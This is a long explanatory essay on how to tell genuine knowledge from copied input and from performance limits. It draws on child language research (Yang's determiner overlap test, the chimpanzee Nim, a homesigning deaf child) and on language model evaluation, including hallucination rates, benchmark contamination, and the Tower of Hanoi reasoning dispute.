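Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* tests models on 3,000 factual questions without answer options, which makes lucky guesses rarer. The firm reports a "hallucination rate", the number of wrong answers divided by all responses that were not correct, including partial answers and refusals. The rate is meant to show how often a model answers when it should have declined. In autumn 2026 it was 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, the lowest of any model, and 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon. In September, Artificial Analysis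 (2026) reported that the rate on the previous version of the test had fallen from 92% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for its successor, GPT-6 Astra, both at maximum effort. Accuracy rose only modestly, so most of the change was in how often the model answered when it should have declined.

The calculation behind the "hallucination rate" does not distinguish guesses from learned answers, though the name suggests it does. If a model has learned a common misconception and states it without guessing, the error still counts towards the rate, while a guess that happens to be right counts as knowledge. A low rate is not a sign of knowledge either, since a model that declined every question would score 0%. In an earlier ranking by Artificial Analysis, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate, at 1%. In April, Artificial Analysis (2026) had found that GPT-5.5 was the most accurate model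 on the test, with 57% of its answers correct, but had a hallucination rate of 86%.

Artificial Analysis also publishes a net score for *AA-Omniscience* (2025), the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. At launch, only three models had a positive score. A year later the highest was 54, even though the firm had removed questions that had become too easy. Under this rule, answering raises a model's score on average whenever it has a better than even chance of being right. If it has a 40% chance on each of 100 questions, it does best to decline them all, and nobody will see the 40 or so correct answers it could have given.

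In the published figures, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 answered 68% of the questions correctly and had a net score of 46. It must therefore have got 22% wrong and declined or only partly answered about 10%, which gives a hallucination rate of roughly 70%. Gemini 4 Carbon's net score of 54 and hallucination rate of 11% imply that it got about 59% right and 5% wrong, and declined or partly answered more than a third. Fable gave more correct answers, but Carbon would have matched it by getting about a quarter of the questions it declined or partly answered right. We don't know whether Carbon could have done this, because it did not attempt most of those questions.

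## Output that copies the input

A clear, correct output can still be a copy of something the speaker has heard. A child who says "the bathroom" may have combined two words or repeated a phrase. To tell which, a researcher needs to know the input distribution, meaning the forms that a child or a model has encountered and how often each occurred.

Copying can make a speaker look more competent than she is. Suppose a mother has said "the dog" 60 times and "a dog" 40 times, and her child only repeats these whole phrases, in the same proportions. If the child mentions a dog five times, she has a 91% chance of using both determiners. "Dog" will then raise the child's overlap score, even though she doesn't know that "a" and "the" are related.

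The input can also hide competence. A child who has rarely heard a word may be slow to find it or may get it wrong, even if she knows the rule that applies to it. Her mistakes are then better evidence of how often she has heard the word than of her grammar.

A child who copies and a child who combines words freely will differ most on nouns they have heard with only one determiner, because the copier can never use such a noun with the other determiner. But nobody has a complete record of what any child has heard.

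### A learner that only memorises

Yang tested the copying explanation with a model that only copies. He gave it the determiner-noun phrases from 1.1 million utterances that adults had addressed to children, roughly as much speech as a child may have heard when she starts to combine words. For each of the nine child samples he had compared with his formula for a fully productive speaker, he drew the same number of phrases at random from the adults' speech, with common phrases more likely to be drawn. He then calculated the overlap score and repeated the process 1,000 times.

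The memorising model scored lower than the children in all nine comparisons. If it had been equally likely to score above or below them, and the comparisons were independent, the chance of this would be 1 in 512. But the comparisons are not independent, because three of the samples pool speech from the same six children who produced the other samples. Counting only the other six comparisons, the chance is 1 in 64, which is still fairly good evidence that the children did something other than repeat adults' phrases at random.

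Vocabulary may explain part of the difference. Yang's article describes matching the number of phrases, but not the number of different nouns. Adults use a wider range of nouns than toddlers do, which probably lowered the model's overlap. A fairer test would limit the model to the nouns each child used and the number of times she used them.

Pine and colleagues raised a different objection to the 2010 manuscript in which Yang first made this argument. They said that most constructivist models assume at least some productivity from very early on. Tomasello, for example, argued in 1992 that young children have a productive category of nouns but do not yet generalise across verbs, which would make them less productive than adults but still able to do more than repeat what they hear.

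Rowland (2019), in *Principles of scientific inquiry*, gives the example frames "where's the X" and "that's a Y". A child with these frames could hear a new noun in one and use it in the other, which Yang's model could never do. She would score higher than the model without having a category of determiner.

Yang argues that the children were not mixing memory and grammar either. A mixture would produce scores between those of the memorising model and a fully productive speaker, but the children's scores matched the productive speaker's. However, samples of this size would rarely reveal a child who relied on memory only occasionally, so his results are much stronger evidence against pure copying than against frames or an occasional memorised phrase.

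### Nim's signs

The chimpanzee Nim Chimpsky is the best-known case in which copying misled researchers. Terrace, Petitto and colleagues (1979) report in *Can an Ape Create a Sentence?* that he learned 125 signs of American Sign Language. His teachers recorded his signing by whispering the signs into a tape recorder. They reported more than 19,000 combinations of two or more signs, of 5,235 different types, from his 18th to his 35th month.

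At first these records looked like evidence of grammar. Nim put a verb before "me" or "Nim", as in "tickle me", 788 times, and used the opposite order only 158 times. He also produced too many different combinations to have learned them all by rote. A habit of putting some signs first and others second did not seem to explain the pairs either. When the researchers used such habits to predict how often each pair would occur, the correlation with the actual frequencies was almost exactly zero.

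Terrace and colleagues changed their minds after studying three and a half hours of videotape, which recorded the teachers' signs as well as Nim's. They found that 87% of his utterances came directly after a teacher's, compared with 69% for children at a similar stage. Of the utterances Nim made directly after a teacher's, 39% contained only signs that the teacher had just made. They give a figure of 18% for children, but as a share of all utterances. Nim's share of all utterances is about 34%, nearly twice as high.

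Children also copied less as they grew, down to 2% at a later stage. When they reused an adult's words, they often added something. Such expansions made up 21% of their utterances but only 7% of Nim's, and he mostly added a few all-purpose signs, such as "me", "hug" and "eat". His signing also overlapped with his teacher's in 71% of the utterances the researchers examined, usually because he had started while the teacher was still signing.

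Neither Nim's teachers nor the many fluent signers who observed him had realised how much he depended on the teachers' signs. The researchers had photographed him signing "me hug cat", and only later noticed that the teacher in the pictures was signing "you" while he signed "me" and "who?" while he signed "cat".

They found the same pattern in films of other apes. Washoe, an earlier chimpanzee, had become famous for signing "baby in my drink" about a doll in a cup. On film, her teacher pointed at the doll and then at the cup, and Washoe signed in that order. All 35 of Washoe's multi-sign sequences in one film followed a similar utterance or a prompt from her teacher. Film-makers presumably chose the most impressive scenes, so spontaneous combinations were probably uncommon, though a short film cannot rule them out.

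Copying accounts for only about a third of Nim's utterances on the videotapes. Terrace and colleagues think many of his combinations were unstructured strings of signs, each of which suited the situation on its own. If Nim wanted a banana, "banana", "eat", "me" and "Nim" were all reasonable signs to make, in any order. His most common four-sign combination was "eat drink eat drink". His average utterance did not get longer over 19 months, while children's did.

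Yang later tested Nim's signs without relying on anyone's interpretation of the videotapes. He looked at eight types of combination in which a sign from a small set, such as "give" or "more", occurred with one from a larger set, such as "apple" or "eat". Nim had produced many combinations from relatively few signs, so a signer who combined them freely should have had a high overlap score. Nim's scores were well below the predictions. This supports the conclusion drawn from the videotapes, but it does not show that Nim copied, because the calculation does not use what his teachers signed.

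Both analyses concern one animal, and Yang notes that Nim's signs were the only public corpus from ape language research. By the exact version of the rule of three, one failure in one attempt is compatible with a success rate of up to 95%. That calculation ignores everything else we know about chimpanzees, but another chimpanzee, or Nim with different teachers, might have learned more. Columbia News' *Project Nim Revisited* reports that the project's objectivity and ethics remained controversial long after it ended. Terrace still says that Nim could not use words in conversation, "let alone form sentences".

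### A child with no language to copy

Some deaf children cannot learn the speech around them and have hearing parents who do not expose them to a sign language. These children invent their own gestures, known as homesign. Homesign is a rare case in which researchers can rule out memorised phrases, because nobody has shown the child a language to copy.

*Statistical evidence that a child can create a combinatorial linguistic system* (Goldin-Meadow and Yang, 2017) applied Yang's formula to one such child, David, using 11 recordings of about two hours each, made when he was between two years ten months and five years two months old. One comparison was between pointing at a thing and making a gesture for its kind, such as flapping his hands for a bird. David referred to 392 things in these ways, 2,297 times in all, and used both methods for 88 of them. His overlap score was therefore 22.4%, and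 the formula predicted 19.4%. Across 12 such comparisons, his scores agreed with the predictions about as closely as the hearing children's had.

The agreement is less impressive than it looks, because the predictions depend on David's own habits. Goldin-Meadow and Yang measured how strongly he preferred one form over the other for each thing, and used the average preference to calculate the expected score. At the extreme, a speaker who used every noun with only one determiner would have a measured preference of 100%. Her expected and observed overlap would both be zero, so she would pass the test without ever combining anything freely.

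They had a good reason to measure the preferences. People talk about ice cream being eaten much more often than about ice cream melting, so the ratio that suits "a" and "the" may not suit other constructions. But the choice of ratio greatly affects the predicted overlap. In 2013 Yang assumed a ratio of two to one for all the hearing children. With that ratio, the formula would predict an overlap of about 43% for David's 392 things, nearly twice his actual score. If Yang also used a fixed ratio for Nim, the test Nim failed was harder than the one David passed.

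David's use of both methods for as many as 88 things is more persuasive, since nobody had given him a language to do it in. One child is enough to show that something is possible, but a single chimpanzee's failure doesn't show that it is impossible.

David did see other people's gestures, since hearing parents move their hands when they talk. Goldin-Meadow and Yang cite earlier work that found these gestures were not the model for homesign. *Deaf homesigners can create the foundations of phonetics and phonology* (Kita, Brentari and Goldin-Meadow, 2025) likewise compares the handshapes of deaf children with those of their hearing mothers. A second concern is that coders had to interpret David's meanings, and they knew which toys he was playing with and sometimes heard his parents explain what he meant. Two coders agreed on the type of sentence 94% of the time, but they could have made the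 same generous assumptions.

### Each noun as a weighted coin

Hearing children have a language to copy, so researchers must work out how far the children go beyond it. Meylan and colleagues built a statistical model to estimate this directly. It treats each noun as a weighted coin that the child flips whenever she uses the noun, saying "the" for heads and "a" for tails. The coin for "bathroom" might come up heads 90% of the time, and the coin for "bath" only 30%.

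The weight of each coin depends on what the child has learned from any times she has heard that noun, and on what she knows about nouns in general. A parameter called η (eta) measures how much she learns each time she hears the noun, and ν (nu) measures how strongly she applies her general knowledge. If ν is close to zero, she applies almost nothing she has learned from one noun to another, so a child who has heard only "the bathroom" will say only "the bathroom". As ν increases, the coins' weights become more alike. If ν were infinite, they would all be the same, which is what Yang's formula assumes.

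In a model of this type, the expected share of "the" for a noun is (νμ + ηh)/(ν + ηn), where μ is the average share of "the" across all nouns, n is the number of times the child has heard the noun with either determiner, and h is the number of those times it came with "the". Suppose μ is 50%, η is 1, and a child has heard an unfamiliar noun once, with "a". If ν is 0.2, she will use "the" with it about 8% of the time. If ν is 3, she will do so about 38% of the time. She has heard the same thing in both cases, but she generalises much more in the second.

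Researchers never have all of a child's input, so the model also has to estimate the unrecorded part, which it assumes resembled the recorded part. It then searches for the values of η, μ and ν that best explain what the child said, and gives a range of plausible values for each. A small corpus produces a wide range, so it is clear when there is too little evidence to decide.

Meylan and colleagues applied the model to 27 children, dividing each child's phrases into an earlier and a later half and estimating how much ν had changed between them. For 16 children, the estimated range for the change was too wide to be useful. Most of these children were recorded for no more than an hour a week, starting after their second birthday.

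The clearest result came from the Speechome corpus, which follows one child from nine to 25 months of age. Its makers recorded nearly 70% of the child's waking hours, and the transcribed part contained about 4,300 determiner-noun phrases from the child and 196,300 from caregivers. The child's productivity was low at first and rose rapidly from about 24 months. This was the only child whose increase met the researchers' strict standard, a 99.9% interval that excluded zero. The increase met that standard in three of the four ways they prepared the child's data.

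Three other children showed increases at the ordinary 95% level in at least one version of their data. With so many children and up to seven versions for each, chance alone could have produced a few results like these. Productivity seemed to fall in some older children, perhaps because they had gone through a phase of saying things like "a sky" and then learned that adults rarely do.

Meylan and colleagues conclude that children start with little grammatical knowledge but begin to generalise very quickly. This favours the constructivists, although the change came faster than many of them had proposed. The evidence for this rapid change depends heavily on one child. Repetition within a game could also distort the estimates, as in the Manchester comparison, because the model treats each use of a noun as independent of the others.

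Vázquez Martínez and Yang correctly object that the model could not reach a stable answer for most of the children because so little of their input was available. But an inconclusive result is better than a precise answer drawn from the same few recordings.

### A learner whose whole input is known

In *Using computational modeling to validate the onset of productive determiner noun combinations*, Raquel Alhama, Ruthe Foushee and colleagues dealt with the missing input by studying a computer model alongside 64 American children. Researchers had filmed the children at home for 90 minutes every four months between the ages of 14 and 58 months. The team counted a child as productive from the first session in which she used at least two nouns with both "a" and "the".

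By this criterion, 63 of the 64 children became productive, at an average age of about 30 months, roughly nine months after they first used a determiner. The researchers interpret the delay as a period in which children could say "a dog" but did not yet know that "a" and "the" were interchangeable.

Small samples may partly explain the delay. Alhama and colleagues point out that 53 of the children had used at least two nouns twice each in an earlier session, and so could have met the criterion sooner. But at the typical ratio of 2.5 to one between a noun's two determiners, a fully productive child who uses two nouns twice each has only a 17% chance of using both determiners with both nouns.

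The researchers also checked whether the children had simply become more talkative. They cut each child's first productive session down to the number of determiners she had used in her most talkative earlier session, and did this 100 times. The shortened samples still met the criterion 20% of the time, which they contrast with 0% in the earlier sessions. But the earlier figure had to be zero, because they had defined the first productive session as the first one to meet the criterion. A child with a constant 20% chance in every session would fail four times on average before her first success, without learning anything in between.

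The children also produced phrases that their parents never used in the recordings, but this is weak evidence that the phrases were new to them. The recordings covered ninety minutes every four months, about 0.1% of a child's waking time, so a child could easily have heard "the pineapple" on another day.

Alhama and colleagues could rule this out for their model. They trained a small neural network from scratch on the speech of all 64 sets of parents, adding one session at a time. They trained it to fill in missing words, without giving it any grammatical categories. They then took sentences that the children had said, such as "Where is the stroller", removed the determiner and had the network fill the gap. They judged its answers by the same two-noun criterion.

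The network also became productive at about 30 months' worth of input, and it produced combinations that were absent from its training text. Across children, the session in which the network first met the criterion correlated closely with the session in which the child did (0.71). A simpler model, which predicts words from short sequences from its training text, was less productive than the children.

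The network therefore shows that a learner can go beyond its input without starting from a category of determiner, but not that the children learned in the same way. The network filled gaps in the children's own sentences, so a child who talked about more things also gave it more chances to succeed, and this could account for some of the correlation. It could also use the rest of the sentence as a clue, and might have learned, for example, to predict "the" after "give me" whatever the noun was. Vázquez Martínez and Yang add that a child could meet the two-noun criterion with four phrases memorised from unrecorded speech, and the network's success does not rule that out.

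### Test questions in the training data

Researchers who train a small network themselves can know everything it has read. Developers of commercial language models rarely publish the training text, so researchers usually can't know everything those models have read, just as they can't know everything a child has heard. If the training text includes a benchmark's questions and answers, which evaluators call benchmark contamination, a model may do well by remembering them.

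Memorisation can raise a test score considerably. If a model has memorised the answers to 30% of the questions and scores 80% overall, it must have answered only 50 of every 70 remaining questions correctly, or about 71%. An evaluator with access to the training text can search it for the test questions, but a search for exact matches will miss translations and rewordings.

Evaluators can also write new questions that are as similar as possible to the old ones. In 2024 Hugh Zhang and colleagues did this for GSM8K, a widely used set of school arithmetic problems, writing more than 1,000 new problems that matched the originals in style and difficulty. Some models scored up to about eight percentage points lower on the new problems, and models that were more likely to reproduce the original questions word for word tended to lose more. But the leading models of the time did about equally well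 on both sets, so although they may also have seen some of the original problems, they evidently did not need to remember them.

Contamination is also a problem for tests of grammar. Vázquez Martínez and Yang tested 45 language models on recordings of the 12 British children in the Manchester Corpus. They removed "a" or "the" from something a child had said, gave each model the conversation up to that point, and recorded the probability it assigned to each determiner. They then calculated the overlap score from these probabilities.

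Researchers also tested whether children used determiners appropriately in conversation. If a mother asks, "Is it the dog or the little boy?", a child normally answers "the dog". But if she asks, "Have you ever had an itch?", the child may point to one and call it "the itch". When two adults use the same noun in successive turns, the second speaker changes the determiner 21.5% of the time. The children did so 22.6% of the time, which was not significantly different.

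Thirty of the models passed the overlap test, but only two passed both tests. Those two had learned from 100 million and 30 billion words, whereas the children had probably heard 10 to 20 million. Two models trained on about ten million words changed the determiner roughly 43% of the time, as if their choices depended little on what the speakers had in mind. The overlap test was lenient because the researchers calculated the expected score from each model's own preferences, as Goldin-Meadow and Yang had done for David. They had to set aside four models that always predicted the same determiner.

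Many of the 45 models had probably read the Manchester transcripts during training. A model that remembered them could reproduce the children's choices without understanding when to use "the". This casts more doubt on the two successes than on the failures, since most of the models failed at least one test despite this possible advantage. All 45 models had fewer than a billion parameters, so the results are weak evidence about the leading models of 2026.

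### Likely and unlikely answers

A model may be more likely to answer a question correctly when the answer resembles text in its training data, even if the question itself was not in that data. Thomas McCoy and colleagues demonstrated this in *Embers of Autoregression* (2024) with a simple code that replaces each letter with the one 13 places later in the alphabet. Decoding takes the same steps for every message, but GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was a likely English sentence and only 13% when it was an unlikely sequence of words.

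Neither figure is a good measure of whether GPT-4 could use the code, because its preference for familiar text could have distorted both. When the message was a likely sentence, GPT-4 could decode a few words and guess the rest, so 51% may overstate its ability. When the sentence was unlikely, it might work out a letter correctly and then replace the word with a more common one, so 13% may understate that ability.

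Later in 2024 the same group tested o1, OpenAI's first model trained to reason at length before answering. It decoded 92% of the likely messages and 47% of the unlikely ones. Both scores were much higher than GPT-4's, but a gap between likely and unlikely messages remained. Both models are now old, so these figures may not describe current ones. The method is still useful because an evaluator can hold the procedure constant, vary only how familiar the answer is, and see whether the score changes.

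### Removing a construction from the training text

Researchers who train their own models can go further and delete a construction from the training text. If a model still learns the construction, it cannot have copied it. In *Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena* (2024), Kanishka Misra and Kyle Mahowald deleted phrases such as "a beautiful five days", which are odd because "a" normally goes with a singular noun. English speakers accept these phrases but seldom use them.

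Misra and Mahowald trained small models on about as much text as a person might meet while growing up. From one version of the text, they removed every example they could find of the construction in "a beautiful five days". Models trained on this version still preferred that phrase to scrambled alternatives such as "a five beautiful days", though less reliably than models trained on the full text. These models also learned the real construction better than other models learned an artificial one with the words in the wrong order.

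The models had apparently generalised from related phrases, since they did worse when the researchers also removed expressions like "a few days", where "a" likewise comes before a plural noun. In another experiment, models learned the construction better from varied examples than from examples that repeated the same words. A child who hears "the" with many different nouns may have a similar advantage over one who hears it with only a few.

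In *Filtered Corpus Training* (2024), Abhinav Patil and colleagues used the same approach on a wider range of grammatical patterns. They removed one pattern at a time from the training text and found that two types of network still did surprisingly well on the missing patterns. Qing Yao and colleagues' experiments with datives also belong to this line of work.

These experiments come closer than any recording of a child to showing that a learner has gone beyond its input. The strength of their evidence still depends on how thoroughly the researchers removed the construction, since an automatic search can miss unusual examples. They also require training a new model for every version of the text. This is affordable for small networks, but it would be impractical to retrain a leading commercial model from scratch to find out how it learned to produce phrases like "a beautiful five days".

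## Limits on producing an answer

A speaker can know a rule, want to use it and still fail, because producing an answer takes memory, time and attention as well as knowledge. Even adults have trouble with some sentences that follow the rules of their own language.

### Clauses inside clauses

"The mouse the cat chased escaped" has one clause inside another, and most people understand it. Adding a third clause by the same rule gives "The mouse the cat the dog bit chased escaped", which hardly anyone can follow on first hearing. In 1964, George Miller and Stephen Isard asked students to memorise such sentences. The students generally coped with one nested clause but did much worse with two or more.

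The usual explanation is that a listener has to remember each unfinished subject until its verb arrives, and three are too many. With a pencil, she can match each subject to its verb: the dog bit the cat, the cat chased the mouse, and the mouse escaped. Similarly, few people can multiply two six-digit numbers in their heads, but this doesn't show that they don't know how to multiply.

A memory limit also explains why English speakers can overlook a missing verb. Edward Gibson and James Thomas reported in 1999 that English speakers found sentences like "The apartment that the maid who the service had sent over was well decorated" about as acceptable as complete ones, although "the maid" has no verb. Apparently the speakers had forgotten that it needed one. But in 2010 Shravan Vasishth and colleagues found that German readers did not make this mistake in German. German often puts several verbs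 at the end of a sentence, so these readers had more practice with them. If practice changes the memory limit, knowledge and processing are harder to separate than the pencil example suggests, as Tomasello and Abbot-Smith would expect.

### Children who leave out subjects

Two-year-olds learning English often say things like "want more apple". Nina Hyams proposed in 1986 that they start with a grammar like Italian's, in which "parla inglese" ("speaks English") is a complete sentence. On this account, they have yet to learn that English requires a subject.

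Paul Bloom argued in 1990 that children who leave out subjects already know that English sentences need them, but drop them because long sentences take too much effort. He used the recordings of Adam, Eve and Sarah, and left out anything that could have been a command, since English commands need no subject. On average, the verb and the words after it made up a longer string when the subject was missing. This string was also longer after a pronoun such as "I" than after a full noun phrase, as one would expect if a longer subject leaves less room for the rest of the sentence.

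Hyams and Kenneth Wexler replied in 1993 that Italian adults, who can manage long sentences and whose grammar lets them omit subjects, show a similar pattern. The link between omitted subjects and length therefore doesn't show that the speaker's grammar requires a subject. They also doubted that a general lack of capacity could explain why the children dropped subjects so much more often than objects. Bloom had suggested that this difference arises because the start of a sentence is the most demanding part, when the speaker still has the rest to plan.

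In 1991 Valian found that American two-year-olds used subjects about twice as often as Italian children did. This is also a problem for Hyams's original proposal that both groups had the same grammar.

### Testing a performance excuse

Bloom's argument is reasonable, but a familiar objection is that a theorist can blame any failure on memory or attention. An explanation based on a performance limit should therefore meet two requirements. Researchers must be able to use the limit to predict which items will fail, preferably from something measurable in advance, such as length. Easing the limit, without giving away the answer, must also restore success.

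Neither requirement is enough by itself. A person who has only half learned a rule will also do worse on long or complicated items, and help that makes a task easier may also teach the rule.

Valian and her colleagues ran both kinds of test on missing subjects. In 1996 they asked two-year-olds to repeat sentences, so the researchers, not the children, chose the content and length. The less advanced children dropped more subjects from the longer sentences. In 2005 Valian and Stephanie Aubry had children hear and repeat each sentence twice, and the children included more subjects the second time. Their grammar can hardly have changed between attempts, but they had heard the subject twice by then, so they may have had a better chance to copy it.

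### Demands unrelated to the ability

A test may be difficult partly for reasons unrelated to the ability it is meant to measure. Psychologists call these extra difficulties task demands. Larger numbers make an arithmetic question require more skill at arithmetic, whereas putting the sum into a story makes it require reading as well. Infants of six to nine months can look at a named object long before they can name it themselves.

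Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, tested whether demands unrelated to the ability being measured hurt weaker models more, as they seem to hurt younger children more. They used 13 openly available models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine a model's behaviour. To test grammar, they showed each model two sentences, such as "Rachelle had bought that chair" and "Rachelle had bought that chairs", and asked it to reply 1 or 2 to indicate which was more correct. They also checked which sentence the model assigned a higher probability, which doesn't require it to understand the question. The models generally did better on the second test, and the gap tended to be smaller in larger models.

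The researchers found the same tendency when models predicted the last word of a passage, and when they wrote or selected the answer to a number puzzle. One model, OLMo 7B, also showed its abilities earlier in training when the test made fewer demands. But the gap hardly changed with size in the Pythia family of models, and in a fourth set of tasks the effect of size was not statistically significant.

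Those tasks were trick questions. If a chair and a coat cost $13 together and the chair costs $10 more than the coat, the coat costs $1.50, though many people say $3. In the easier version, the researchers only compared the probabilities of the correct answer and the tempting one. A model with no relevant knowledge will get about half of these comparisons right and almost none of the open questions, so its scores on the two versions will differ widely even if it has no hidden ability. The small models gave the correct answer a slightly higher probability than the tempting one, but they gave odd answers a higher probability than either. The grammar test is better evidence, because both versions offered two options and guessing would have helped equally, but the effect of model size there only just reached significance (p = 0.046).

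### Trained people and untrained models

Extra demands can also make a comparison between people and machines unfair. Yair Lakretz and colleagues tested whether people and language models could match each verb to the right subject in sentences with nested clauses. On the hardest sentences, the models did worse than people and sometimes worse than chance. Andrew Lampinen pointed out in *Can language models handle recursively nested grammatical structures?* (2024) that the people had received instructions and training, while the models had to complete the sentences with no explanation or examples.

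Lampinen gave large models a short prompt containing less material than the training people received in the original comparison. With this prompt, the models did better than the people had, and they still succeeded on sentences more deeply nested than any tried on people. He also reanalysed the human data and found that people might not have been above chance on the difficult sentences at first either. The original comparison therefore partly reflected practice that the people had and the models lacked.

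The prompt may have taught the models something as well as revealing what they knew. The people's training may have done the same, so this objection can't justify giving examples to only one group. A fair test of untrained ability would compare the models' first answers with the people's.

### "The Illusion of Thinking"

In June 2025 a dispute began over whether failing to write out a long solution shows a failure to reason. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) gave puzzles of increasing size to reasoning models, which write out their working at length before they answer. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the solver moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks this takes at least 2^n − 1 moves, which is 31 for five disks, 255 for eight and 1,023 for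 ten.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the five-disk puzzle almost every time, but the models' accuracy collapsed at around eight disks. Near that point they also began to write less working, although they were well below their output limit. Giving them a method for solving the puzzle did not help. The Apple researchers concluded that the models had not developed a general ability to reason.

In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply written largely by the AI model Claude Opus, Lawsen (2025) blamed the design of the experiments. Lawsen objected to the limit of 64,000 tokens (the chunks of text that models read and write) per answer. At ten tokens a move, a 13-disk solution needs about 82,000, so no model could have written it out. Lawsen also objected to the scoring of River Crossing, a puzzle in which pairs of actors and agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with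 someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too. With six or more pairs and a boat for three, the puzzle has no solution, but the researchers had counted every failure against the models.

The second complaint was correct, and Shojaee and colleagues dropped those puzzles in a revised version, along with Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks. But neither flaw explains the main results. An eight-disk solution needs only about 2,550 tokens, and the models were already failing at River Crossing with three pairs, which takes 11 moves. Lawsen acknowledged that the Hanoi collapse came well before the limit, and suggested that models stop early because they misjudge how much they can write. In one replication, a model wrote that it would stop "to avoid making this too long". That may explain unfinished answers but not wrong moves. Shojaee and colleagues found that the first wrong move in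 the eight-disk puzzle typically came around move 40 or 50.

Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that would solve the puzzle with 15 disks, and nearly all the programs worked, though Lawsen ran only a few trials. Asking for a program removes the need to write out 32,767 moves, but it also changes what the test measures. Programs for the Tower of Hanoi are common in textbooks and online, so a model could reproduce one from memory.

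### Small slips in long solutions

A more plausible limit is that small errors add up. If a model gets 99.5% of its moves right and never corrects a mistake, its chance of solving the puzzle is 0.995 raised to the number of moves, which is 86% for five disks, 28% for eight and less than 1% for ten. Because each extra disk doubles the number of moves, a small, constant error rate looks like a sudden collapse in a plot of accuracy against the number of disks.

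*Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of models including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro on nine kinds of puzzle, which again found sharp drops in accuracy, often of more than 50%. The paper proposes that a model that really reasons should get worse gradually, while one that relies on shortcuts should collapse. But it also gives the formula for accumulating errors, which predicts a collapse in the Tower of Hanoi even if the model uses the correct method throughout.

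However, a constant error rate does not fit all the results. If the rate were constant, the first mistake should come at about the same move regardless of the number of disks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got more than 100 moves right with 10 disks but made a mistake before move 50 with 12.

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested whether answer length explained the Tower of Hanoi failures by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time. It still failed consistently from about eight disks. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) reports that no answers were cut off in puzzles of up to eight disks. Together, these results make the output limit an unlikely explanation for the failures. They don't rule out accumulating slips, because an eight-disk puzzle solved in short batches still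 takes 255 moves, and the model can make a mistake on any of them.

The results for River Crossing were different. When Dellibarda Varela and colleagues used only solvable puzzles, Gemini solved some with 100 pairs and a boat for four, which took up to 200 moves. It had the most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where very few sequences of moves work. Length was clearly not the problem in these smaller puzzles, since Gemini did better on much longer ones.

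### Predicting and reducing the errors

Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, turned the idea of accumulating slips into a formula. They suppose that at each step a model should attend to a few relevant tokens, but also gives a little weight to irrelevant ones. The resulting errors grow with the length of the task, and the model produces a wrong token when they pass a threshold. The formula has two adjustable numbers: r, which reflects the amount of noise, and q, which is roughly the number of ways in which the model could plausibly go wrong. If q is 2, the formula for accuracy simplifies to

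accuracy = 1 − e^(−1/(rc²))

where c is the length of the task. With r at 0.0001, accuracy is 98% for a task of length 50, 63% for length 100 and 22% for length 200. A model can therefore be almost perfect on short tasks and fail most long ones without any change in its method.

Raju and Netrapalli tested the formula on eight tasks and three models, with about 200,000 prompts. In their version of the Tower of Hanoi, they labelled the disks at random so that a memorised solution would not work, and they supplied a simple rule for choosing which disk to move. Accuracy still collapsed as the number of moves grew, closely following the formula. They attributed this to an accumulation of small random errors rather than a failure of reasoning.

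The good fit supports this conclusion only moderately. The researchers chose r and q separately for each model and task to match the results, and many falling curves would fit about as well, including, they report, a version in which errors accumulate more slowly. Estimating r and q from short tasks and then predicting accuracy on long ones would be more convincing.

Their attempts to change the results are more informative. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy on ordinary addition did not follow the formula at all, perhaps because it used different methods for numbers of different lengths. The formula fitted when the prompt made it use a single method. For multiplication, a new prompt had the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash label each digit with its place in the number, which should make the relevant digits easier to pick out. Flash then did better than Pro with an ordinary prompt. We would expect this kind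 of improvement if Flash's earlier errors reflected performance rather than capability, but the new prompt also told it how to do the multiplication.

Shojaee and colleagues argued that supplying a method should have helped their models if finding the solution was the hard part. This is reasonable for the Tower of Hanoi, since the method they supplied gives every move. But for the puzzle Checker Jumping, the supplied method only tells the solver to try moves and back out of dead ends. A model that follows it still has to search for the solution, so its failure doesn't show that it couldn't carry out known steps.

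Researchers can also look at the kind of mistake that ended a solution. *LEAD* (2026) gives models the best strategy for both puzzles and has them write down the position after every move. This separates a badly chosen move from a correct move after which the model records the position wrongly. The second kind of mistake would point to a limit on keeping track of the position rather than ignorance of the strategy.

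### A thousand people in a line

Jiang and Zhai (2026), in *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested a simpler rule. They told models, in jumbled order, who was in front of whom in a line, then asked whether the person at one end was in front of the person at the other. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 (at its minimum reasoning setting) answered at least 94% of the questions correctly for lines of up to 128 people. With 1,024 people, they scored 77.5% and 76.0%. A model that worked out 55% of the answers and guessed the rest would score 77.5%, since half its guesses would be right.

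Jiang and Zhai count a model as competent only if it answers correctly at every problem size and in every equivalent wording. They start from Chomsky's idea of competence, but theirs is stricter. A person who heard 1,023 statements about who is in front of whom, only once, would do badly too, but she would still know that if Amy is in front of Bob and Bob is in front of Carl, then Amy is in front of Carl.

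The test may not require that rule. The person at the front appears in only one statement, which puts her in front of somebody. A model can answer by finding this statement, without following the chain, so a model that fails with 1,024 people may have failed to find one sentence among a thousand.

GPT-5.4's score across all sizes up to 1,024 people rose from 77.1% with reasoning switched off to 99.9% with reasoning set to high. The questions were the same and nobody had taught the model the rule in between, so its failures without reasoning were mostly failures to use a rule it already knew. The same is probably true of the two older models, though this experiment did not test them. With 2,048 people, GPT-5.4 on the high setting scored 94.0% on the original wording but only 65.0% when some statements said "behind" instead of "in front of". The researchers also changed how they chose which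 statements to reword at that size, so length may not be the only reason for the lower score.

Another model, Qwen3.5-27B, ran with reasoning switched on and an output limit of 24,000 tokens. On the original wording, essentially every answer it finished was right, but it scored only 87.0% because unfinished answers counted as wrong.

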